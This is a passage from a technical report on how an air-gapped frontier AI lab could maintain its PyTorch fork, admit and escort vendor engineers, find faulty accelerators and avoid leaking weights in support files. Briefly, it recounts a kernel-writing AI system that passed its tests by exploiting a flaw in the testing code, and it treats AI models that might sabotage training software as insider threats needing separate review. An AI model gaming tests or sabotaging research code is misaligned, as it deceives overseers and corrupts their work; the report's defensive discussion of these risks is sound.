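Merge conflicts carry a similar risk. Traditional merge tools leave a conflict unresolved if they can't handle it, so an engineer knows where to look. According to *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a language model almost always produces an answer, however hard the conflict is. *Merge-Bench* (2026), which collects 7,938 real conflicts, found that some models do leave conflicts unresolved, which may be more useful to a lab than a plausible wrong answer.

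Models that write kernels can also find ways to pass a test without doing the job. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that it said produced CUDA kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. Outside users soon found that one of the kernels was slower, and the company acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing code.

Agents might reduce the work in the PyTorch estimate. PortGPT succeeded on about 66% of the newer cases overall. If an agent did equally well on the lab's 200 conflicts a year, and engineers spent an hour reviewing each answer and redid the 68 failures by hand, the work on conflicts would fall from 800 hours to 472. Monthly rebasing would still need 1.1 engineers because of the testing. If agents also ran the builds and tests, cutting the time people spent on each rebase from 120 hours to 30, the total would fall to about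 half an engineer.

This assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they missed an error in one of every 50 answers they accepted, the lab would add about three faults to its training software each year. Engineers could look for these faults by running the short comparison they use for package updates on the fork and unmodified PyTorch, with any deliberate differences switched off.

The lab also should not let the same model both write and approve changes to the software that trains its successor. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might sabotage research as a form of insider threat. A different model could review each change, with a person approving anything that affects how the lab trains or tests its models.

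### Keeping the means to rebuild

Under control SA-20, the draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) advises keeping the source code, build scripts and tests of custom-made components. NIST wrote SA-20 for critical components that an organisation can't make safe in other ways. The draft doesn't list which components are critical, so each lab would have to decide whether PyTorch or NCCL qualifies.

The same advice makes sense for any private fork, but a lab would also need to store the exact versions of the compilers and other packages that its build scripts call, since the scripts are of little use without them. It should also keep the unmodified upstream code and record each local change as a separate patch, with the reason for it, a test that fails without it, and the name of someone who understands it. At each rebase, engineers could then run the tests against the new upstream version and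 drop any patch that version no longer needs.

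## Bringing vendor engineers inside

An isolated lab can maintain its own fork of PyTorch, but some faults are in the hardware or in closed code that only the manufacturer's engineers know well. Those engineers can't log in remotely across an air gap and have to come to the machine, so the lab must decide whom to admit and who will watch them.

### What vendor engineers do

The work starts with bring-up, the testing between hardware delivery and the first training run. The summary of a talk at the engineering conference @Scale (2026) about bringing up a large cluster of Nvidia GB200 systems lists health checks, rack tests and slow machines among the talk's topics.

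Engineers then tune the cluster. NVIDIA routinely finds that its partners' clusters train 8 to 12% slower than its reference design, even with identical hardware and the same model. The cause is often a combination of settings in the operating system, the server's start-up firmware and NCCL, each of which slows training by a few percent. On the example cluster, a 10% shortfall would waste the computing power of about 3,300 accelerators.

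The most detailed recent account of debugging comes from Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, where a team trained the open language model Apertus in 2025 on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, include staff from Nvidia and from HPE, which built the machine. They describe these faults, among others:

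| Fault | Stopgap | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|
| Network congestion delayed control messages | Changed the networking library libfabric | libfabric 2.2 |
| Nvidia's runtime compiler crashed as jobs started | Built a container with a newer copy of the compiler | A later Nvidia container |
| The driver flooded some processor cores with interrupts | Turned off the feature responsible | Nvidia driver R565 |
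| Cached files filled the accelerators' memory | Cleared the cache before each job | Nvidia driver R570 |
| A Linux bug crashed servers during long runs | Patched Nvidia's kernel module to avoid it | A newer Linux kernel |

The network fault required the most outside help. Communication slowed as jobs grew, so the team measured each type of exchange at different sizes. The team and the vendors found that certain control messages shared a traffic class with ordinary data and were being delayed behind it.

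An isolated lab could have applied most of the stopgaps itself. Nvidia's kernel modules are open source, and clearing a cache only takes administrator rights. When PyTorch's compiler rejected an unusual function in the Apertus model, the centre's engineers wrote a CUDA kernel to replace it. But only Nvidia could supply the newer copy of the runtime compiler and the lasting fixes for three of the five faults.

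Vendors also help customers get good performance from a new kind of chip. Meta had trained its recommendation models on Nvidia accelerators for years before it adopted AMD's MI350X. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), the report on that work, lists 12 AMD employees among its 58 authors. It describes new matrix kernels, changes to AMD's communication library and a formula for choosing a fast kernel for each matrix shape. For one model, these and other changes made training 1.5 times as fast as it was with a direct port.

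AI agents now do part of this job. When one of Meta's attention kernels ran at half the speed of the Nvidia version, an agent found that many threads were competing to update the same numbers. It rewrote the kernel to combine the updates locally first, which cut the time from 32 to 14 milliseconds. Across dozens of kernels, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time. A frontier lab could run similar agents inside the air gap if it imported the profiling tools and engineers wrote down their tuning methods for the agents to follow. The agents would help much less with closed firmware.

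### Why a resident engineer still needs colleagues outside

A vendor engineer who works permanently at the site can read error codes, recognise known faults and suggest workarounds. But no single engineer knows the whole product. Only the few people who wrote a particular part of the firmware may be able to explain a crash in it, and the source code is on the vendor's network.

The vendor also has test hardware that a customer can't easily copy. Tom's Hardware visited Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab, where engineers quickly set up and swap whole racks and were running OpenAI workloads on the new Vera Rubin systems. Engineers there can try to reproduce a fault that appears only with a certain combination of rack, switch and firmware, and test a fix.

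The resident can't simply send logs to these colleagues. Sandia National Laboratories' *Non-Possessing Subcontractor Security Requirements Plan* (2025) covers suppliers whose staff need security clearances to work at the US weapons laboratory, but which may not store or receive classified information on their own premises. An engineer under such a plan may be unable to show the supplier's office a fault that they can see in full. A private lab would need a similar rule for its own secrets.

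The vendor could let its resident engineer bring the source code inside on a computer whose contents the lab's staff can't read. The engineer could then trace a crash in cuBLAS to the line that caused it and perhaps compile a corrected version. For accelerator firmware, the vendor would still have to sign the correction outside. The vendor might refuse this arrangement because it would leave some of its most valuable code on a customer's site.

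### Five ways to arrange support

The table compares five arrangements. The delays are estimates for a site whose staff have already passed vetting.

| Arrangement | Delay | Main cost | Is knowledge current? | Insider risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident vetted vendor staff | Minutes to hours | About five engineers per round-the-clock post | Less so the longer they stay | Few people, with constant access |
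| Vetted vendor staff on call | Hours to two days | Retainers, and vetting people who rarely come | Yes | More people, with occasional access |
| Unvetted vendor staff under escort | One to several days | Escorts' time | Yes, with the widest choice of specialists | Depends on whether the escort understands the work |
| Lab staff first, vendor second | Minutes for known faults, days for others | Training, spare parts and salaries | Only if the lab keeps importing it | Few outsiders, but more powerful insiders |
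| Cloud company runs the cluster | Minutes to hours | The company's fee | Yes, if it runs similar clusters elsewhere | A second company's operations team has access |

Resident staff are expensive because faults can happen at any hour. If an engineer works 1,700 hours a year, filling one post around the clock takes just over five people, and separate posts for chips, servers and network equipment would take 15 or 16. Resident engineers would also lose touch with their company's newest products. The lab could have them spend every other quarter back at the vendor, but then it would have to vet twice as many people, and each of them would take knowledge of the lab's methods to a company that also serves its rivals.

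AI companies already place staff close to military customers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. A Cambridge researcher told Biddle that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. The German news site heise, quoted in a social media post by Penfrat (2026), reports that OpenAI employees work inside military commands to support the AI on site. This work involves deploying finished models and building tools around them, whereas repairing a training cluster would require much deeper access to the hardware.

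Large AI companies already handle many faults themselves. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that Meta's engineers sometimes needed hours or days to find the one machine that had stalled a job, so the company built Fault Analyzer to locate it. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's own diagnostic system, used on about 100,000 GPUs for a year and a half, diagnosed 97.5% of difficult performance problems. A lab could run tools like these entirely inside the air gap, but they only identify the faulty part or program and can't correct a vendor's closed code.

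The cloud arrangement is now coming to US intelligence agencies. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to large AI labs and has experience with large clusters, announced that it would run its platform inside SCIFs, the sealed facilities where agencies work with classified intelligence. The defence contractor Leidos, which has experience with secret clusters, will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

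An SL5 lab would find this harder to accept. Whoever administers the machines that hold the weights could do great damage, so the cloud company's administrators would need the same vetting as the lab's most trusted staff. The cloud company would still depend on Nvidia or AMD. Nvidia has found that its partners' clusters run slowly, which suggests that even specialist operators need the chip maker's help.

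Trained lab staff are probably the best choice for most work, with a few vetted vendor engineers on call. The lab could add resident engineers during bring-up and in the first months with a new generation of chips, when unfamiliar faults are most common.

### How long vetting takes

DCSA, a Pentagon agency, investigates most people who need a US security clearance. Its latest figures for employees of private companies, which ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026, are averages for a first clearance.

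| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

These averages cover all cases, whereas officials used to report only the fastest 90%. By the older measure, the government-wide time for high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret access, was 148 days in early 2026, against a target of 75, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The figures aren't fully reliable, since GAO cites a 2023 review in which several intelligence organisations had not recorded their processing times accurately.

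According to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80% of new workers begin after a preliminary check, which takes about 24 days for high-risk positions. This check is only a partial review, so it would be a weak basis for letting someone touch the machines that hold a lab's weights. Moving a vetted person to another organisation within the Pentagon takes up to two days. A vendor engineer who already has a clearance, perhaps from supporting the weapons laboratories' El Capitan supercomputer, could therefore start much sooner at another government site.

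A clearance may not be enough for the most restricted intelligence material, which requires a separate nomination. In March 2026 an industry representative complained to NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors, that problems with these nominations had gone unresolved for over a year.

A private lab without classified work generally can't sponsor anyone for a government clearance. Thiergart and colleagues instead propose a private system with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. People at the top level face verified interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving. The draft leaves open whether this would be enough without government help. The restrictions would also be awkward for vendors, because Nvidia would lose some of its best support staff if its engineers couldn't work on a rival lab's cluster afterwards.

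If SenL-5 vetting took as long as a Top Secret clearance, it would take about eight months, but the SL5 plan allows only six for the whole switch. The lab would have to choose its vendor engineers and start vetting them before it decided to isolate itself.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Escorting seems to avoid the wait, because only the escort needs a clearance. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed how escorting had worked for nearly a decade in Microsoft's cloud for the US Defense Department. The department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but many of Microsoft's engineers were abroad, including in China. Officials suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to maintain the cloud. The manager who negotiated for the company told ProPublica that hiring them would have cost too much.

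Microsoft instead used "digital escorts", US workers with clearances. An engineer in China would open a support ticket, and an escort would pick it up and join the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's system.

The escorts often couldn't judge what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job starting at $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed technical skills only as "highly preferred". Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He said the escorts' main purpose was to keep engineers from viewing passwords and customer data. Using escorts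 also meant that someone witnessed the work and that there was a record of it.

Microsoft said its escorts received specific training and an internal process checked whether requests were safe. ProPublica didn't identify any attack carried out through an escort, but such an attack would be hard to recognise afterwards. The systems held sensitive data below the classified level and weren't air-gapped, but the weakness in the escorting could exist anywhere.

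Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded within days that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain the department's systems, ProPublica reported. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for that work. In August ProPublica obtained a security plan Microsoft had given the department, which did not mention foreign engineers. Hegseth later announced an audit.

According to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025), the department banned technology suppliers in September 2025 from using staff based in China on its systems and required records of any maintenance by foreign engineers. The requirement for records suggests that foreign engineers elsewhere may still do some of the work, despite Hegseth's statement. Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts.

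NIST guidelines, which ProPublica quotes, already recommended "technically qualified" escorts for maintenance staff. But an escort who can judge a firmware engineer's commands could almost do the repair alone, and such people are scarce and expensive. A lab could manage with less expert escorts if the visitor wrote out the commands in advance. The escort could then use one of the lab's own models to explain each command, and staff could test the whole sequence on a spare server first.

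### Escorts under the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues require strict escorting in control PE-2(3). All hardware on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, a physically hardened area. Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter one without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and the lab's own SenL-4 staff, needs continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, who must log everything the escorted person does.

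The control doesn't specify how technically skilled the escort must be, so a lab that followed only its wording could repeat Microsoft's mistake. The draft gives the weight enclaves some extra protection through the signed-code rule and a ban on interactive coding, so a visiting engineer couldn't type in a new diagnostic script on the spot. These restrictions would stop a malicious "fix_servers.sh" unless the lab's own reviewers approved it, but they would also slow down legitimate debugging.

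The number of escorts depends mostly on how much work vendors do. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 training interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 66 a week. The other figures in this estimate are assumptions.

| Vendor work in the Red Zone | Assumption | Escort hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Half of the 66 interruptions need a two-hour visit | 66 |
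| Debugging and tuning | Two engineers, 40 hours each | 80 |
| Planned maintenance | One engineer, 20 hours | 20 |
| Total | | 166 |

That would take about five full-time escorts. If the visitor doesn't count as one of the two authorised people, every visit needs two SenL-5 holders, and the total doubles to 332 hours, or about ten escorts. The estimate leaves out failures that don't interrupt training, such as a broken spare power supply.

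Bring-up would require far more escorting. If vendor technicians spent four hours on each of the 4,096 servers over 12 weeks, and each technician had an escort, the lab would need 34 escorts working 40 hours a week. The lab could avoid most of this escorting by finishing the installation before any protected information arrived. But a spy among the technicians would then have weeks to tamper with the hardware, so the lab would have to inspect it before closing the zone.

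The lab can reduce the weekly escort hours by training its own SenL-5 technicians to replace parts, which would remove the 66 hours for repairs. Seating the two visiting engineers together with one escort would remove another 40. That would leave 60 hours a week, a little under two full-time jobs, which is few enough that the lab could assign the escorting to engineers who understand the commands they are watching.

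## Finding faulty hardware in a large isolated cluster

A large training run splits one job across thousands of servers, so a fault in any of them can stop or corrupt it. An air-gapped lab has to find the faulty server with tools already inside the air gap and replace parts from its own stock.

### How training hardware fails

A crash is usually the easiest failure to trace, because the process ends with an error message and the log often includes the machine's name. In a hang, one accelerator stops making progress and the rest wait for it, with no immediate error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that NCCL may wait 30 or 60 minutes before reporting a timeout.

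A slow node keeps working but delays every training step, because the other machines must wait for its results. If one server took 20% longer per step, the example cluster could lose as much computing power as if about 5,500 accelerators were switched off. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL* (2026), and those from faulty hardware can last much longer.

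Silent data corruption occurs when an accelerator returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Possible causes include manufacturing defects that tests missed, ageing circuits, and voltages or clock speeds set too close to the chip's limits, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

### How one wrong multiplication reaches every copy

A large run trains many copies of the model at once, each on different text. Each copy calculates a gradient, which shows how to change every weight to reduce the model's errors. The machines average the gradients, and every copy applies the same average. In the simplest version, with *N* copies and a step size *s*, each weight *w* changes as follows:

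new *w* = *w* − *s* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*.

If a faulty multiplication adds an error *e* to one copy's gradient, the average across *N* copies is wrong by *e*/*N*, and every copy makes the same wrong change. With 1,000 copies, an error of 0.001 shrinks to a millionth and probably does no harm, but an error of 10 million makes the average wrong by 10,000. If the faulty result is "not a number" (NaN), which represents an undefined value, the average is also NaN and every copy fails at once.

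The copies of the model still match afterwards, so comparing their weights won't reveal the fault or its source. Real training software also rescales gradients, which can limit an error's size, and keeps a running average of them, which can carry the error into later steps. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade while others do lasting damage, and that the largest immediate errors aren't always the most harmful.

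### How often hardware interrupts training

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and 47 planned ones. It attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automation handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

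The table compares those causes with the ones in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The percentages are calculated from the papers' counts, because some percentages printed in the Llama 3 paper don't match its counts. For example, it gives 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of 419, but the correct share is 35.3%.

| Cause | Llama 3 | Later job |
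|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on a server's internal PCIe links | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| NCCL timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Silent data corruption (later job includes other numerical errors) | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
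| Other | 65 (16%) | 127 (19%) |

The Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or 0.00047 per GPU per day. At that rate, the example cluster's 32,768 accelerators would have about 15.5 interruptions a day, or one every 93 minutes.

The later job had a lower failure rate, which is the source of the 66 interruptions a week in the escort estimate, or about one every two and a half hours. Meta attributes the fall in GPU compute faults to its work on specific faults and to aggressively removing faulty GPUs. Some of the newer failures came from a firmware bug that made storage drives read-only. An isolated lab could fix such a bug only by importing new firmware.

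Failures may rise faster than in proportion to cluster size. The same Meta paper gives one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, whereas scaling up the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would give one every 50 minutes. At the higher per-GPU rate, the example cluster would have about 26 interruptions a day.

New chips can also be less reliable at first. Zhang and colleagues report that the training-failure rate on Meta's AMD MI350X accelerators has more than halved from its peak, as engineers fixed memory faults and silent corruption that appeared only at scale. An isolated lab that adopts a chip early would face such early failures with less outside help.

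### What studies of silent corruption found

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because they gave wrong results. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. The software performed every calculation in a fixed order, so any difference in the results had to come from the hardware.

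The size of the errors varied widely between servers. On the worst server, about 2.9% of the numbers from one type of calculation were wrong, while three servers made no errors in that test. The error in a single step's gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. During pretraining, the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, looked almost the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the weights drifted apart. One server showed no problem for 450 steps before its model began to drift.

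Drift isn't necessarily harmful. When the team fine-tuned a model on question-answering tasks, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's model. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model got every question in that test wrong. Each experiment used a single server, so the results don't show how much averaging across thousands of healthy machines would help.

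Two studies from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, cover production clusters. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The example cluster runs 35 million GPU-hours in about 45 days, so at the same rate its staff would find a faulty accelerator every three or four days. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the monitoring period to five in the second as ByteDance removed bad GPUs.

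*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the faults, but 40% appeared around a year after deployment. Error rates usually rose once a fault appeared. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal, so ordinary monitoring wouldn't have found these GPUs.

These rates are hard to compare because each company counts only what it can detect. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini, according to Ma and colleagues. Meta recorded six in 54 days while training Llama 3. Without ByteDance's extra checks, 15 of its 18 incidents would probably have gone unnoticed, so the older counts may be far too low.

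Simulations allow more trials but may use unrealistic faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's individual logic gates and found that most corrupted results had more than one wrong bit or became a special value such as zero or NaN. Experiments that flip only one bit at a time therefore miss most of the errors a real chip might make.

### Finding the faulty machine

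Wan and colleagues describe a sequence of checks that starts with the cheapest. An isolated lab could run all of it inside the air gap:

1. Monitoring software checks every server every few seconds for dead network cards, missing accelerators, high temperatures and similar signs. It removes a server with a clear fault at once.
2. If the cause isn't clear, the system stops the job and runs the chip maker's tests. It then checks the connections inside each server and between neighbouring servers.
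3. If everything passes, it restarts the job, in case the fault was temporary.
4. If the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes.
5. If that doesn't help, it replays the job on small groups of servers to find the one giving wrong results.

In 19 large jobs, removing obviously faulty machines resolved 32.5% of failures, restarting resolved 22.7%, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2%. Only 1.2% needed the group replay. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of a 256-GPU cluster where restarting resolved a much higher share of failures, 73%.

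The group replay can search a large cluster in two rounds. Engineers could assign the example cluster's 4,096 servers to a grid of 64 rows and 64 columns, then run each row as a separate small job, followed by each column. If one row and one column give wrong results, the faulty server is where they cross. Two faulty servers could leave four crossings to check.

Hangs and slow nodes need different diagnostic methods. For a hang, Meta's software maps which accelerators are waiting for which others, then follows the chain to the one holding up the rest. It identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 hangs that engineers caused deliberately. For a slow job, it looks for the accelerator that spends the least time in shared communication, because the slowest one arrives last and doesn't have to wait for the others.

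ByteDance often removes a whole group of suspect servers without waiting to learn which one is at fault. When one job hung, the company removed six servers and restarted it. Several days of stress tests later showed that two of the six had defective GPUs. Removing the whole group uses more spare machines but keeps the cluster working.

Silent corruption is hardest to find because the fault comes and goes. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU and got a wrong result once. If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, engineers need about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 150 for that GPU. Some of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared in every replay, and others appeared in only one replay in 100 million.

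Meta built a test that runs the same short training job on many servers and compares the saved models. The test forces each operation to give the same output for the same input, so all healthy servers should produce identical models, bit for bit. This is useful because finding faulty servers by guesswork is slow. Seven servers caused all 37 of Meta's interruptions from numerical errors, but each investigation took hours or days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

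A short standard test can miss a fault that appears only with particular data, so Zheng and colleagues replay the actual job from a recent checkpoint. They split the cluster in half, give both halves the same data and compare short fingerprints of the intermediate results. If the fingerprints differ and it isn't clear which half is right, healthy spare machines run a third copy. Engineers can then remove the suspect group and resume training within an hour, while the search for the exact GPU continues separately. The method found every known defective GPU in their production data and 91% of the faults they deliberately introduced.

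This works only if the training software is set to perform calculations in the same order every time. ByteDance keeps that setting on during normal training and measured a speed difference of less than 0.01%. An isolated lab with its own PyTorch fork would have to preserve the setting whenever it rebased.

Lei and colleagues also check results while the job runs. Training software often calculates some values twice to save memory, so their system compares the two results. It also uses checksums to test matrix multiplications. In production, the whole system slowed training by 0.86%. The checksums are harder to adopt. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that most of the matrix arithmetic runs in closed vendor libraries, which an outside checking program can't modify. A lab might have to write its own matrix kernels to use the checksums.

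Comparing machines can help tell a hardware fault from bad software. If one accelerator gives a wrong answer and others running the same code don't, the hardware is the likely cause. The comparison won't detect a malicious library that gives the same wrong answer on every machine.

After removing a suspect server from the job, technicians can run longer stress tests and move its accelerators to another server to see whether the fault follows one of them. Restarting the server can hide a fault without repairing it. One GPU studied by Lei and colleagues passed every test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the model's developers kept them out of large runs. An isolated lab could use such machines for small experiments.

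Engineers must also decide which checkpoint to return to. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that, in small models, repeating only the latest step can undo most of the harm. That works if the fault is detected immediately. But when Zheng and colleagues introduced faults, monitoring the loss caught only 16% of them, on average 127 steps late. The lab should therefore keep some older checkpoints and replay training from a checkpoint before deciding that it is clean.

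### What isolation takes away

An isolated lab loses most of the benefit of the chip maker's experience with other customers. If a defect affects one accelerator in 10,000, the example cluster would have about three faulty ones, too few to show a clear pattern, while the manufacturer might see hundreds. ByteDance has a very large fleet but still relied on a vendor's analysis to explain why its GPUs were ageing. Nvidia studies silent errors "from silicon to data centers", according to @Scale's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*. A lab could import the manufacturer's findings, but they may not cover the lab's unusual workloads.

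Vendors also keep some diagnostic tools in-house. The lab can run Nvidia's DCGM tests, including the *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD)*, which check a GPU's arithmetic units, data transfers and memory. The deepest level of testing takes about 90 minutes and may miss some errors, according to Dell's *PowerEdge*. But for one error code, Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage* tells customers to contact the hardware vendor, which can run its own diagnostics. The lab should ask for those tools in the purchase contract, in a form that works offline.

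Even the vendor's tests miss many silent faults. In a study by Lei and colleagues, the tests caught only two of eight faulty machines, though the researchers had expected about 70% based on earlier work. They think the rate was so low because all eight machines had passed strict tests before entering the cluster. Zheng and colleagues found that hardware tools caught 30%.

A GPU that corrupts training but passes NVIDIA's Field Diagnostic test might not qualify for replacement. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, the test determines whether a GPU qualifies for return, and NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023) treats a pass as a sign that the hardware is sound. The return request should also include the test's log file, which the lab would have to clear for release.

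The lab may be unable to return a faulty part. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, but circuit boards also have small permanent memory chips for firmware and settings, where an insider could hide secrets. Storage drives are riskier because they may contain checkpoints, and a broken drive may not respond to a command to erase it. Encryption reduces this risk if the key was never on the drive.

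A cautious lab would therefore destroy any part that had been inside the weight enclave. It would then need a contract that replaces failed parts without requiring their return, as some server makers already offer for drives. The manufacturer would lose the chance to examine the part, so it might never find the cause of a recurring fault. The lab could let the manufacturer's engineers examine failed accelerators on site before technicians destroy them.

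### How many spares to keep

The number of spares depends on how often parts fail and how long replacements take to arrive. If *f* accelerators fail each week and resupply takes *L* weeks, an average of *f* × *L* replacements will be on order at any time. Failures come at random, so to have a spare available about 99% of the time, the lab needs a total of roughly

*S* = *fL* + 2.33 × √(*fL*).

Meta attributed 30% of the interruptions in its later job to faults in GPU memory or GPU compute. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 20 such interruptions a week. Many need only a restart or reset, so the table has one column for replacing half of the affected accelerators and another for replacing all of them.

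| Resupply time | Spares at 10 failures a week | Spares at 20 failures a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 18 | 31 |
| 4 weeks | 55 | 101 |
| 12 weeks | 146 | 277 |
| 26 weeks | 298 | 574 |

An isolated lab can reasonably plan on twelve weeks to order each part, inspect it for tampering and test it before use. The 146 spares would add only 0.4% to the number of accelerators, but over a year the lab would destroy about 520 accelerators, or 1.6% of the cluster.

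Parts that rarely fail need proportionally more spares. If a type of switch fails once a month and takes 12 weeks to replace, an average of about three replacements will be on order, but the lab needs seven spares.

The lab also needs complete standby servers, so that training can resume while technicians make repairs. If half of the 66 weekly interruptions put a server out of use for two days, about nine servers will be out at a time. The same formula gives 17 standbys, and more if the lab removes servers in whole groups, as ByteDance does. Small clusters need more standbys in proportion to their size. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU run that kept four spare servers for 60 working ones. The standbys can repeat calculations from the main job while they wait, which would help catch silent corruption.

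The assumed failure rate looks plausible. Thirty-three repairs a week is about 3.5% of the example cluster's servers a month. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, though it doesn't say whether those rates are for servers or individual parts.

The formula assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. A bad batch or a firmware bug could break many parts at once, and ageing could slowly raise the rate. A lab that planned for 10 failures a week and a 12-week resupply would have about 26 of its 146 spares on the shelf on an average day. If failures then doubled, those 26 would run out in less than three weeks, long before any extra orders arrived.

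## Asking for outside help without leaking secrets

When an isolated lab can't diagnose a fault using its own tools, it may have to ask the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer's engineers usually want files from the failing machine. Those files describe the lab's hardware and software, and some can contain its model weights, so the lab needs to know what is in each file before sending it.

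### What a support file contains

In *Logs for troubleshooting*, the GPU cloud company Nscale asks customers who report a fault to send the output of Nvidia's bug-report script and a bundle from the server's management controller, plus the host's logs if available. It also asks them to run the commands with administrator rights where possible, which makes the logs more complete and therefore more revealing.

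The bug-report script that NVIDIA includes with its Linux driver gathers system logs, a list of the server's devices and the status of each GPU. NVDebug, the tool that makes the management-controller bundle, also collects network details and the controller's list of user accounts, according to NVIDIA.

The customer can't read all of this output. According to Nvidia, the script usually calls a second program that saves the GPU's internal state as binary data, which only its internal tools can interpret. On Blackwell machines, a full report also includes internal register values and raw firmware diagnostics (Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs*). A reviewer can't confirm that this data is harmless. The lab could ask Nvidia for an offline decoder, or run the script only on machines that have never held secrets.

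| File | Typical contents | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor bug report | Device list, system logs, driver state | Hardware, software versions and machine names |
| Core dump | A crashed program's working memory | Keys, passwords, source code and training text |
| GPU memory dump | Weights, intermediate results, kernels | Part of the model and the code that runs it |
| Profiler trace | Name, size and timing of each operation | Model shape and how the lab divides the work |
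| Training log | Loss, settings, file paths, sample answers | Cluster size, training method and data sources |

A profiler trace can reveal a model's architecture even though it contains no weights. The sizes of the matrices give the width of the model's layers, and the number of times the same pattern repeats gives the number of layers. If a training log states the text processed per second both in total and per accelerator, dividing the first by the second gives the size of the cluster. Sample answers are also sensitive. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect because a rival could use them to train a copy.

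A GPU memory dump is the most dangerous file on the list because it can contain the model's weights. Kaichao You (2025) explains in *CUDA Core Dump* that engineers have to turn on GPU crash dumps. Once they do, Nvidia's software by default saves everything in the GPU's memory when a kernel crashes, which can be hundreds of gigabytes for a large model. If an accelerator has 192 GB of memory and the weights fill one terabyte, one dump could hold up to about 19% of the model, and dumps from six accelerators could together hold all of it.

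That worst case applies to an accelerator that is only running the model. During training, the memory also holds gradients and running averages. In a common arrangement, the working copy of the weights takes up about an eighth of the total, so one memory dump would hold at most 2.4% of the model.

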